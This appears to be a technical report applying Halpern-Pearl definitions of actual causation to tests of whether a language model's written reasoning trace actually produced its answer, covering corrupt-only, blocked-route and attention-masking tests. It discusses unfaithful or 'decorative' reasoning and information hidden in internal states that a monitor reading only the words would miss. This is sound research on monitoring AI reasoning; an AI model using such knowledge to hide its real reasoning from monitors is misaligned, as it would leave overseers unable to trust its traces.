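2. With L = 1 and MD = 0, there is a fire, so AC2(b) holds. The only other variable in Z is the fire itself, and returning it to its actual value of 1 changes nothing.

The updated definition adds the case where W′ is empty and MD keeps its actual value of 1. There is a fire in that case too, so the lightning is a cause under both definitions, and by symmetry so is the match.

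The modified definition does not permit this contingency, because the match actually dropped. We can hold MD at 1 or leave it alone, but either way the forest burns without the lightning. L = 1 alone therefore fails AC2(aᵐ), and so does MD = 1. Changing both prevents the fire, and neither change is enough alone, so the pair L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 satisfies AC2(aᵐ) and AC3. The pair is therefore a cause, and the lightning and the match are each part of it.

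In ordinary speech, two events jointly cause a fire when the fire needs both. The modified definition treats those events as two separate causes. It counts two events as a joint cause when stopping the fire requires removing both. *Actual causality in fault trees* proves more generally that, in systems made only of "and" and "or" connections, a set of basic events is a cause under this definition exactly when removing all of them undoes the outcome and removing only some of them does not.

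The paper's running example is a lock that fails if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to raise an alert. If all three failures happen, the theorem implies that there are two causes: the electricity failure together with the public's failure, and the electricity failure together with the operator's. Each pair combines events from different ways the lock can fail, so events in the same cause do not necessarily work together.

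Halpern sees merit in both verdicts on the fire. Under the original and updated definitions, the lightning is a cause outright, which is arguably an advantage. The modified definition distinguishes fires that needed both events from fires that needed only one. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under the modified definition. Anyone using that definition to check whether an event contributed should therefore look for parts of causes as well as whole causes.

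### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is also perfect, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. Suzy's throw is still clearly the cause, and Billy's is not.

The simplest model has three variables: ST for "Suzy throws", BT for "Billy throws" and BS for "bottle shatters", with BS = ST ∨ BT. It has the same structure as the forest fire model. Each throw is a cause under the original and updated definitions, and the two throws together are a cause under the modified definition.

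Those verdicts would be reasonable if the rocks had hit at the same moment. Unlike Lewis, Hitchcock (2021) thinks in *Pearl on Actual Causation* that most people would call both throws causes in that case. But Suzy's and Billy's throws have the same role in the three-variable model, so no definition based only on its equations could single out Suzy's.

Halpern and Pearl add SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". The equations become:

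- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

Billy's rock now hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. In the actual situation SH is 1 and BH is 0. The following table shows what happens to all five variables under the interventions that matter:

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
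| Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suzy does not throw, and BH stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

#### Why Billy fails

Suppose we try to show that Billy's throw is a cause under the original definition by using the contingency in which Suzy does not throw. We include ST in W and set it to 0.

1. If Billy does not throw either, the bottle survives. AC2(a) holds, so Billy passes the necessity test.
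2. If he does throw, his rock hits and the bottle shatters. So far AC2(b) holds as well.
3. AC2(b) must also hold when we return variables in Z to their actual values. In reality Billy's rock did not hit, so we set BH back to 0. The bottle now survives even though Billy throws, and AC2(b) fails.

Billy's throw could have broken the bottle only if his rock hit it, and his rock did not hit it. The updated definition contains the same check, so his throw fails under that definition too.

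Halpern leaves the other ways of dividing the variables to the reader, but one argument covers them. Any contingency under which the bottle survives without Billy's throw must stop Suzy's rock from hitting and leave BH at 0. If BH is in W, it stays at 0 when Billy throws. If BH is in Z, we may return it to its actual value, which is also 0. Billy's throw does not break the bottle in either case. Putting BS in W and setting it to 0 would not make his throw a cause either, because the bottle would then survive whatever anyone did.

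#### Why Suzy passes

To test Suzy's throw under the original and updated definitions, we can suppose that Billy does not throw. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and stays intact if she does not. When she throws, her rock hits (SH), Billy's does not (BH) and the bottle shatters (BS), just as in the actual case, so resetting any of these variables to its actual value changes nothing.

The modified definition cannot use this contingency, because Billy did throw. Instead, we freeze BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0. Then neither rock hits, and the bottle survives. The witness is the set {BH}, its value 0, and the alternative value ST = 0.

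Billy's throw is not a cause, because if we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still shatters, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

The last row of the table therefore rules Billy out as a cause under the original definition, because he throws and the bottle survives, and it also qualifies Suzy as a cause under the modified definition, because the bottle survives without her throw. The modified definition needs only one intervention, freezing, while the older definitions change a variable and then check that the change was allowed.

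The situation in that row is odd, because Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and still misses. Hitchcock notes that the philosopher Ned Hall has criticised this analysis. However, the row is used to isolate the effect of Suzy's throw through SH, not to predict what would have happened if she had stayed at home. It does this by preventing the change in her throw from also acting through BH.

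Freezing a variable at its actual value is less strange when the backup never starts. In another of Hitchcock's examples, Billy lets Suzy go first and will throw only if she does not, so BT = ¬ST. Three variables are enough here, because BT is actually 0. If we hold BT at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the window stays intact. This example has the same structure as the two assassins, and Suzy's throw is a cause under all three definitions.

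#### Did the extra variables decide the answer?

Halpern and Pearl conclude from the rock-throwing example that a model can show which of two events was the cause only if it includes a variable whose value depends on which one it was. Lawyers look for the same kind of evidence when they argue from the side on which a bullet entered. A model with only a question, a trace and an answer may lack a variable that shows whether the answer came directly from the question or through the trace.

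But adding "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits" might look like writing the answer into the model. Halpern and Pearl considered a simpler fix, giving BS separate values for "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock". They thought this bordered on cheating, because one must already know the cause to assign the value.

In response to the worry about SH and BH, Halpern and Pearl also built a model with no such special roles. A rock hits if someone has thrown it and the bottle is not already broken. The bottle is broken if it was broken a moment ago or a rock hits it now. The same equations apply at every moment, and Suzy differs from Billy only in that her rock comes earlier. Her throw is still a cause and his is not. This is a fairly good reply, since one could establish the order of events without first deciding what caused the shattering.

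### Where the definitions agree

An event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three definitions. Halpern's proof takes W to be the empty set. Changing X then removes the outcome, which satisfies both forms of the necessity condition. Returning X to its actual value restores the actual situation, so the sufficiency conditions also hold. If corrupting a trace changes the answer with nothing else altered, the experimenter therefore doesn't need to choose between the definitions.

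Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the original and updated ones. For example, the lightning and the match together are a cause under the modified definition, so changing both removes the fire. To show that the lightning alone is a cause under the older definitions, we set the match to its changed value in the contingency. Removing the lightning then removes the fire, as AC2(a) requires.

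The sufficiency condition must also hold. If the fire did not occur with the lightning restored and the match still absent, then removing the match alone would have prevented the fire. The lightning would then be unnecessary, and AC3 would exclude it from the pair.

The converse is false. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A's dumping is a cause. The fish would have lived if A had dumped nothing, but with A's amount held at 100 kilograms, they would have died whether or not B dumped anything.

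Under the original and updated definitions, whether B is a cause depends on how much A could have dumped. If A could have dumped 50 kilograms, B is a cause, because B's 60 would then have made the difference. B is not a cause if A could only have dumped 0 or 100. The list of possible values in the signature can therefore change the verdict even when nobody disputes what happened.

### Why the choice of variables matters

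Every verdict is relative to a model, and a different set of variables can produce a different verdict about the same events. Halpern shows this by returning to the fire that either event could have started. He adds three variables for the way in which it started:

- LO = L ∧ ¬MD, for lightning only
- MO = ¬L ∧ MD, for the match only
- LM = L ∧ MD, for both

The fire's equation becomes FF = LO ∨ MO ∨ LM. In the actual situation, LM is 1 and the other two are 0. To test the lightning under the modified definition, we freeze LO and MO at 0 and set L to 0. LM then becomes 0, so there is no fire. The lightning is now a cause rather than part of a cause, and the same argument works for the match.

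Halpern then keeps only MO, with FF = L ∨ MO. If we freeze MO at 0, removing the lightning prevents the fire. Removing the match has no effect, because the lightning still starts the fire, so the match is no longer a cause or part of one. These equations have the same structure as the rock-throwing ones, with the lightning as Suzy and the match as Billy.

| Variables added | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
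|---|---|---|
| None | Lightning and match are each a cause | The two are jointly a cause |
| LO, MO and LM | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| MO only | Only the lightning is a cause | Only the lightning is a cause |

All three models give the same outcome for the forest under every combination of lightning and match. An experiment that changed only those two things and recorded whether a fire started could not distinguish the models.

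Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage. A modeler who includes LO, MO and LM signals an interest in how the fire happened, while one who includes only MO signals an interest in whether it was due to the lightning. This is reasonable if the aim is to capture what someone is asking, but it is less reassuring in a test, because researchers could choose variables that give the verdict they prefer.

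That choice has some limits. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that selecting variables is partly subjective, but that the world then determines which equations among them are correct. They also say that different variables should not stand for logically related events. If "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" were separate variables, one could set the first to false and the second to true, which is contradictory.

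The same rule applies to Halpern's fire example. The test that identifies the lightning as a cause sets L to 0 and holds MO at 0 while the match drops. MO therefore has to stand for a separate event, such as flames spreading from the match, that could fail to occur even when the match drops alone. If MO just meant "a match without lightning", that setting would contradict itself. *Actual causality in fault trees* makes a similar point about its intermediate variables, which represent events that one could change independently of their inputs. "Billy's rock hits" clearly represents such an event, since someone could catch the rock.

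*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) proves that adding variables to a model can switch its verdict between yes and no indefinitely, even if every addition preserves the relations among the existing variables, unless one also excludes abnormal situations. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a lawyer could fairly attack a model whose verdict keeps changing this way. If the verdict stops changing at some point, however many more variables one adds, they consider that a strong reason to accept the model at that point.

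## What do the definitions say about a model with two routes to its answer?

The model discussed earlier answers 17 to "3 × 4 + 5" whether or not someone spoils the arithmetic in its trace. A causal model needs extra variables to show which route produced the original 17, as it did in the example of the rocks and the bottle. The four small causal models below add these variables. They are this report's own application of the published definitions, and their equations are short enough to check by hand.

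### Four models of one right answer

Each model has the same five variables, with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- T: the trace states the right result.
- D: the direct route delivers the right result, because the model has worked it out from the question.
- RT: the answer draws on the trace.
- RD: the answer draws on the direct route.
- A: the answer is right.

In all four models A = RT ∨ RD, and in the actual run T and D are both 1. D differs from RD as Billy's throw differs from Billy's hit, because a result can be available without the answer using it. The models differ only in the equations for RT and RD.

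| Case | Equations | Actual RT | Actual RD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes operate | RT = T, RD = D | 1 | 1 |
| Trace first | RT = T, RD = D ∧ ¬RT | 1 | 0 |
| Direct route first | RD = D, RT = T ∧ ¬RD | 0 | 1 |
| Trace unread | RT = 0, RD = D | 0 | 1 |

When both routes operate, the answer is overdetermined. The trace-first model is a case of preemption, with the same equations as the rock-throwing example and the trace in Suzy's role. The direct-route-first model swaps the roles, so the answer uses the internally computed 17 and the trace is the backup. If the trace is unread, nothing in it can affect the answer under any circumstances.

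The equation A = RT ∨ RD is a simplification because it treats a corrupted trace as contributing nothing, while a real corrupted trace contains a wrong result that the model may follow. If the model follows it, the answer changes and all three definitions count the trace as a cause. The four models are meant only for answers that stay the same when the trace is corrupted.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) classifies models by what they do when the intermediate result in the text conflicts with the starting expression. A model reasons stepwise if its final value always follows the intermediate result, and skips the step if its final value always follows the starting expression. By this test, all four models here skip the step as long as the direct route works, because the answer stays right when T is 0 and D is 1. This fairly describes how they handle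 a conflict, but in the trace-first model's actual run, the two sources agreed and the answer came from the trace.

### Corrupting the trace, then blocking the direct route

The corrupt-only test sets T to 0 and leaves D unchanged. If both routes operate, RD stays at 1 and the answer is still right. In the trace-first model, RT falls to 0 and RD rises from 0 to 1, so the answer is still right but now comes through the direct route. In the other two models, the answer already came through the direct route and still does. The test therefore gives the same result in all four cases.

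*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which tests reasoning by removing steps, concedes that a model with several working routes to its answer would appear not to use its steps even if it did. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that research on the insides of neural networks has this problem in general, because experiments that change one component at a time will systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient.

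Measuring each link separately doesn't solve this. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he didn't survive because of the boulder. Corrupting the trace in the trace-first model has the same structure. The corruption brings in the direct route, which then produces the right answer, but the answer would have been right without the corruption. A researcher could therefore find a strong effect at each link but no overall effect of the corruption on the answer.

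The blocked-route test removes the backup by setting D to 0 in two runs, one with the trace intact and one with it corrupted, and compares the answers. If both routes operate, the answer is right with the intact trace and wrong with the corrupted one, and the same holds in the trace-first and direct-route-first models. If the trace is unread, the answer is wrong both times, because the block has removed the only working route. The test therefore shows dependence on the trace in every case except the one where the trace is unread, which is a clear improvement on corrupting the trace alone.

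#### Credit for an idle trace

One of those three positive results is wrong. In the direct-route-first model, RT was 0 in the actual run, so the answer came from the direct route and the model did not use the trace. It used the trace in the test only because the experimenter had blocked the direct route. The test shows that the trace could have produced the answer, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that it did.

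Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a bank with the same structure. The bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and gets rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway. If her score had been better, the bank would still have rejected her without looking at it. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test.

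In a blocked-route test of Alice's credit score, we would suppose that she is a man and compare a good score with a bad one. The outcome would depend on the score, although nobody at the bank saw it. Urbaniak and colleagues get the right verdict from the modified definition by holding fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. If she had been a man and had not failed one, she would have got the loan, so her gender was the cause. In this report's notation, her gender is D, her bad credit is T, and failing a check is RT.

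We can say exactly which part of the original definition the blocked-route test leaves out. Take D as the contingency and set it to 0:

1. AC2(a) requires the right answer to disappear when T is also 0. It does, in all four models. Even the unread trace passes, because removing D was enough by itself.
2. AC2(b) requires the right answer to return when T goes back to 1. The run with the intact trace checks this, and it excludes the unread trace.
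3. AC2(b) also requires the answer to stay right when we return other variables to their actual values. The blocked-route test never checks this.

In the direct-route-first model, the actual value of RT was 0. If we set RT back to 0 while D is blocked, neither route contributes and the answer is wrong, even though the trace is intact. The trace fails the sufficiency condition for the same reason that Billy's throw did. The blocked-route test is best described as AC2(a) plus only the easiest part of the sufficiency condition.

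### Freezing what the answer drew on

A further check, which we can call the *reading check*, can supply the missing part. We block D, keep the trace intact, hold RT at the value it had in the unaltered run, and see whether the answer is still right. It is still right when both routes operate and in the trace-first model, because RT was 1 in the unaltered run. In the other two models RT was 0, so the answer is wrong.

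The frozen-route test takes its contingency from the modified definition. It sets T to 0 while holding RD at its recorded value. In the trace-first model, RD was 0. Holding it there prevents the direct route from producing the right answer, so the answer becomes wrong, which shows the trace's effect. In the other three models, RD was 1, so the answer stays right whatever happens to the trace.

| | Both routes operate | Trace first | Direct route first | Trace unread |
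|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt-only test: does the answer change? | No | No | No | No |
| Blocked-route test: does the answer depend on the trace? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frozen-route test: does the answer change? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reading check: does the answer survive? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Original definition: is T = 1 a cause? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Updated definition: is T = 1 a cause? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
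| Modified definition: is T = 1 a cause? | Part of one | Yes | No | No |

Setting D to 0 is a valid contingency under the original and updated definitions in the two cases marked "Yes". In those cases, RT is 1 whenever the trace is intact, so returning RD to its actual value can't make the answer wrong. The updated definition also requires the answer to stay correct when D is returned to 1, and it does. In the direct-route-first model, no other contingency makes the trace a cause, by the same argument that ruled out Billy's throw as a cause.

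Under the modified definition, the frozen-route test is enough to reach the trace-first verdict. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) provides an algorithm that lists every cause under this definition. For the rock-throwing model, it returns Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit. The trace-first model has the same equations, so the corresponding causes are T = 1 and RT = 1, and the idle direct route is not a cause.

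When both routes operate, the case is like the fire that either the lightning or the match could have started. T = 1 and D = 1 are a cause only as a pair, so the trace is part of a cause. A researcher who ran only the frozen-route test would miss the trace's contribution to the answer.

Together, the blocked-route test, the frozen-route test and the reading check separate all four cases, and none of the three is dispensable:

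- Without the frozen-route test, the trace-first model looks the same as the one where both routes operate.
- Without the reading check, an idle backup trace looks the same as a trace that operated alongside the direct route.
- Without the blocked-route test, an idle backup trace looks the same as one the model can never use.

All three definitions classify the last two of these traces the same way, since neither contributed to the answer. The difference between the two may still matter to someone monitoring the model, because on a harder question where the direct route fails, a backup trace would start to determine the answer, while an unread trace would not.

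### What an experimenter has to record and set

The tests become more demanding as they become more informative.

| Test | What to set by hand | What to record in the unaltered run |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt-only | T | The answer |
| Blocked-route | D in both runs, and T in one of them | Nothing, because both runs are altered |
| Frozen-route | T and RD | The answer and RD |
| Reading check | D and RT | The answer and RT |

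Corrupting T only requires editing text. Setting D requires stopping the question from influencing the answer except through the trace, without altering the trace. The two tests that freeze a variable also require access to the model's internal states, so they can't be run on most models that companies offer only through an online service.

An experimenter who could record RT and RD as 0 or 1 would need the tests only to distinguish the last two cases, which share the values 0 and 1. In a real network, the recording would be a long list of numbers with no label to show whether the answer "drew on" that route. Freezing is useful because the experimenter can put those numbers back and see what the model answers without having to interpret them. The experimenter does have to pick the right numbers, which must carry everything the answer took from one route and nothing it took from the other.

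#### Available and used are different recordings

The reading check should not hold the trace-position states fixed as RT, even though they are the obvious candidates because researchers already know how to copy and replace them. RT is supposed to represent the information the model used to produce its answer, and these states store information the model could use, whether or not it did.

Suppose that in the direct-route-first model, the states at the trace's positions contain the 17, but the model doesn't use them for its answer because the direct route has already supplied the number. If we block the direct route and restore those states to their recorded values, the model now gets the 17 from them, so a trace that was originally unused passes a check designed to exclude it. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to hold fixed what the answer's position received from the trace, for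 example the output of attention from the answer to the trace at every layer.

The layer of the intervention also matters. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the states of a written step in Qwen3-4B at layer 4, the answer switched to the predicted one 78.3% of the time. The effect had vanished by layer 20 of 36, and in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B it disappeared between layers 12 and 16 of 28. They suggest that by then the information used from the step has already passed to the later text, which is the problem Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warned about. An experimenter who recorded only the late states at the trace's positions would probably miss most of what the answer used.

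#### When a route contributes by degrees

The four models assume that a route either supplies the answer or doesn't. Real networks add up many partial contributions, which can change whether a route counts as a cause. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) describes a case where Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under the modified definition, Jane's dose is part of a cause if the least Julie could have given was half a lethal dose, but not if Julie could have given nothing. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on options that Julie didn't take.

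The same thing can happen to a trace. Suppose the answer is right if its total support reaches 1, the trace supplies 0.5 and the direct route supplies 1. If an experimenter only halves the direct route, the answer is right with the intact trace (0.5 + 0.5) and wrong with the corrupted one (0.5). If the experimenter removes the direct route completely, the answer is wrong both times, and the experimenter may conclude that the trace contributed nothing. A more thorough block can hide a real contribution, so it seems sensible to try several strengths of blocking and to measure the probability of the answer as well as whether the answer changes.

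#### If nobody can record RT

Someone who can block the direct route but can't record RT can't tell from a positive blocked-route test whether the trace was idle. Dyrkolbotn proposes a default for such cases, the "principle of presumption", under which we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. On that view, we should count the trace as a cause until someone shows that it was idle.

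This is a reasonable default when the aim is to avoid overlooking contributors. It is a poor one for deciding whether to rely on a trace as a safeguard, because trusting a trace the model didn't use is likely to be the worse mistake. For that purpose, a positive blocked-route test alone should count as evidence that the model can use its trace, and should leave open whether it did.

### How close published tests of reasoning steps come

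Several papers apply causal ideas to written steps, and a few cite Halpern and Pearl, but they mostly use one of the simpler tests. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) cite the 2005 definition as inspiration for finding the step that caused an AI agent to fail, where an agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often using tools. They replace one step with a proposed correction, redo everything after it, and score the step 1 if any of three corrections turns failure into success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs.

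This is a but-for test with no contingency, so it can miss overdetermined failures. If two separate mistakes would each have ruined the answer, correcting only the later one leaves the answer wrong, and the later one scores 0. The researchers executed the corrected runs only for the programming tasks. They had to predict the outcome for the other three benchmarks, including the school-maths one, so those scores rest on weaker evidence than a rerun.

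Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, come closer to using a contingency. They alter the numbers in one step of a trace, ask for the answer immediately, and measure how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If N and S are the two falls, the step's score is

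(|N| + |S|) / 2.

If D stands for the earlier steps instead of the direct route, N is a corrupt-only test and S is a blocked-route test. In the idealised models above, N is always 0, and S is 1 unless the step is unread. A step that is read would therefore score 0.5 whether it operated alongside the earlier steps, came first, or sat idle as a backup. S detects steps that a corrupt-only test would miss, but the score can't be used to tell which steps were idle.

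Zhao and colleagues found that about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B, scored 0.005 or less on a set of competition maths problems. They call such steps decorative. But the question remained intact throughout, so a direct route from the question could replace a step that the model had used, and that step would score close to 0. Errors can thus occur in both directions, and the percentages are better evidence of how replaceable the steps are than of how many the model used.

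*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) scores steps with Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which estimate how likely a change in the cause is to remove the outcome or produce it. These measures provide no way to hold an inactive route at its actual value. Urbaniak and colleagues point out that, for this reason, these measures assign Alice's unread credit score about as much responsibility as her gender. The same problem probably arises with an idle step. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) builds a structural causal model over the parts of a single trace, but uses it to estimate how important each part is, not to determine which parts were actual causes.

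The best demonstration that joint changes can identify causes that single changes miss comes from software without a language model. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) studied simple programs that handle payment problems while some of the messages they need are late or missing. Sharma planted two faults in each of 70 episodes, either of which was enough to lose money. Repairing one fault at a time identified the cause in none of the episodes, while searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss identified it in all 70.

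That search would still not separate the cases that matter most here. The smallest set is T and D together in the model where both routes operate, the trace-first model and the direct-route-first model. It is D alone only when the trace is unread. Sharma planted single, joint and overdetermined faults but no separate group of preempted ones, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the search can make this distinction.

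*A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a web page in a catalogue of methods for studying the components of neural networks, does aim at the full definition. It makes a good case for asking about individual inputs, since a component with an average importance of 0.5 might contribute moderately every time, or be decisive half the time and irrelevant otherwise. But nobody has yet written the program the page describes, and its version of AC2 omits the sufficiency condition. Taken literally, that version would make even the unread trace a cause, since setting T and D to 0 changes the answer.

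At least for small causal models, specifying the model is a bigger obstacle than searching it for causes. The algorithm by Woydt and colleagues is practical for models with up to 15 variables, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes a method that finds every actual cause of a network's prediction among its inputs. To use either method on a trace, a researcher would first need variables like RT and RD that correspond to something in the network, and equations for how they respond when the trace or the direct route fails.

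## How can a test corrupt the reasoning and block the direct route together?

Blocking the direct route is harder than corrupting the trace, because no single part of a language model carries information from the question to the answer and does nothing else. Researchers can approximate a block in several ways, most of which set the direct route to a value it did not have in the original run. The original and updated Halpern–Pearl definitions allow this, but the modified definition does not.

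| Operation | Value it gives the direct route | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the question | Not the actual one | Anything the trace restates |
| Replace the question | Not the actual one | A new answer that conflicts with the trace |
| Mask the answer's attention to the question | Not the actual one, unless the answer drew nothing from the question | Information stored in the trace-position states |
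| Hold the trace and its states fixed | Varies it, so this tests the direct route itself | Only what the answer takes straight from the question |
| Unlearn the knowledge behind a step | Not the actual one | Whatever the model did not forget |
| Choose questions the model cannot answer without a trace | The actual one | Direct contributions that work only alongside a trace |

### Deleting or replacing the question

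The simplest way to block the direct route is to let the model write its trace, delete the question, and ask for an answer from the trace alone. But the trace "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17" contains the whole calculation, so the model could ignore the 17 and work it out again. Deleting the question also changes the model's internal states at the trace positions, because the model first computed them with the question in context and now has to recompute them from the trace text alone.

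Replacing the question is an older method. In 2024, Paul, West and colleagues used two measures to study a system in which one model writes the reasoning and another gives the answer. The *controlled indirect effect* is the share of answers that change when a counterfactual trace replaces the original but the question stays the same. The *controlled direct effect* is the share that change when a counterfactual question replaces the original but the trace stays the same.

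The controlled indirect effect is a corrupt-only test, because it changes the reasoning trace but the model can still work from the original question. The controlled direct effect changes the question and keeps the trace fixed. A low direct effect doesn't show that the answer originally came from the trace, because the model may start relying on the trace only when the question changes.

Zaman and Srivastava combine the two kinds of change to study hints. Let x be a question and c the trace the model writes for it, and let xₕ and cₕ be the question with a hint and the resulting trace. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions:

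- natural direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)
- natural indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect tests the hint's influence with the direct route blocked. The hint is missing from the question in both terms, so any difference must come through the trace. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect differed clearly from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata in the prompt gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option.

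This design is neat because it removes one sentence and leaves a question the model can still answer. But it blocks only the hint, and the model can still use the rest of the question directly. The result therefore doesn't show whether the answer to a question that never had a hint came from the trace.

One version of Wei and colleagues' method removes random pairs of sentences drawn from the question and the trace, so it can remove one sentence from each together. But they then fit a linear model with a weight for each sentence but no term for pairs. This model cannot represent a case where either of two sentences is enough, so that removing one has no effect but removing both has a large effect.

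### Masking attention

A more precise way to block the direct route is to leave the question in place but stop the answer tokens from attending to it. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this to make models more faithful.

Attention gives every earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If Aᵢⱼ is the score that position i gives to position j, the weight is

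αᵢⱼ = exp(Aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Aᵢₖ).

CASE sets Aᵢⱼ to −∞ whenever i is an answer token and j is a question token. The exponential of −∞ is zero, so the attention weight is zero too. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and the rule applies to every head in every layer. It takes effect only when the answer begins, so the model writes its trace normally.

Wang and colleagues prove what this achieves in three steps:

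1. With those weights at zero, attention at an answer token combines information only from the trace, the earlier answer tokens and any other unmasked text.
2. The remaining parts of each layer process one position at a time, so they cannot bring information over from the question.
3. The same is true at the next layer, and so on to the top.

If h stands for the states at the trace's positions, it follows that

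p(answer | question, h) = p(answer | h).

The proof removes only the explicit attention path. The model computed h while attending to the question, so h may contain information that the written words do not express, such as facts from the question or an answer worked out from it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and some of the states that Mehrafarin and colleagues copied did hold such answers. Someone who counts the states as part of the trace can accept this, but a monitor who can read only the words would miss that information.

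The timing of the mask also matters. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025), researchers blocked attention to the question throughout generation, after the model had processed the prompt. Some models then stopped writing out their thinking. A mask that starts this early changes the trace as well as the direct route, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

#### The results for Llama 3.1 8B

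CASE combines the mask with training. Wang and colleagues fine-tune a model on ordinary questions, traces and answers, and on three altered sets. The first pairs a question with a wrong answer and reasoning that supports it. The second adds a professor's misleading opinion to the question, and the third removes the question. In each case the model learns to give the answer that the trace supports.

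They tested the mask and the training separately on two sets of multiple-choice science questions. The last four columns show the effect of replacing the trace with dots, cutting it short (early answering), replacing it with reasoning for another answer, and replacing the question. The early-answering score averages over cuts after each sentence, including an empty trace, and is zero if no cut changes the answer. The other three columns show the share of answers that changed.

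| Benchmark | Version | Accuracy | Dots | Early answering | Counterfactual trace | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Original | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 |
| | Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 |
| | Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 |
| | Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 |
| ARC-Challenge | Original | 86.2% | 0.136 | 0.087 | 0.972 | 0.324 |
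| | Training only | 88.8% | 0.140 | 0.092 | 0.998 | 0.188 |
| | Mask only | 84.4% | 0.560 | 0.295 | 0.978 | 0.028 |
| | Both | 86.8% | 0.624 | 0.292 | 0.984 | 0.008 |

The mask accounts for nearly all of the increase in the dots and early-answering columns. It stopped the model from attending to the question's text when it answered, but accuracy barely changed. The traces, their states and the answer options were therefore enough to produce good answers. Most of the answers changed when dots replaced the traces.

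That is very close to a blocked-route test, since it compares an intact trace with a corrupted one while the question is masked in both runs. The result shows that the model can use its trace, but not whether the trace supplied the answers before masking. A proper test would also check, for each question, that the masked model with an intact trace gives the same answer as the original model, because two versions with similar accuracy can make different mistakes.

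The 0.610 is closer to its maximum than it looks. A model that saw only four answer options and guessed at random would repeat its earlier answer a quarter of the time, giving a figure of about 0.75. Some of the shortfall may come from the options, which CASE leaves visible so that the model knows what it is choosing between. The model could pick the same likely-looking option again even with the mask in place and the trace removed.

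The dots are another possible leak, because they can attend to the question and the answer can attend to them. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) placed meaningless "filler" tokens between a question and its answer. On a task about counting variables in code, they could predict the right answer from the states at some of these tokens better than without filler. They warn that a classifier may find information that the model doesn't use.

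The analysis is simpler if the mask stays on permanently, because the masked run is then the actual run and much less of the direct route remains to hide the trace's effect. If corrupting the trace then changes the answer, the trace is a cause under all three definitions. CASE can thus make a masked model depend on its trace, but the original model may not depend on its own.

#### Signs of a leak

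Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the question instead of masking it, using the fully trained Llama model. On ARC-Easy, the share of answers that changed with dots was 0.374 under deletion and 0.636 under the mask. They prefer the mask because it preserves the states the model formed while reading the question. Under deletion, replacing the question still changed 20.2% of answers, which is odd because a deleted question can't influence the answer. This probably reflects changes in the answer options or random variation between runs.

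The results on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, suggest a more serious leak. Masking the whole question hides the claim the model has to judge, so CASE normally masks 80% of the question's tokens. Wang and colleagues varied this share in the trained Llama model. Replacing the question changed 22.6% of answers with no mask and 65.0% with a complete mask, although the mask should have made the question matter less.

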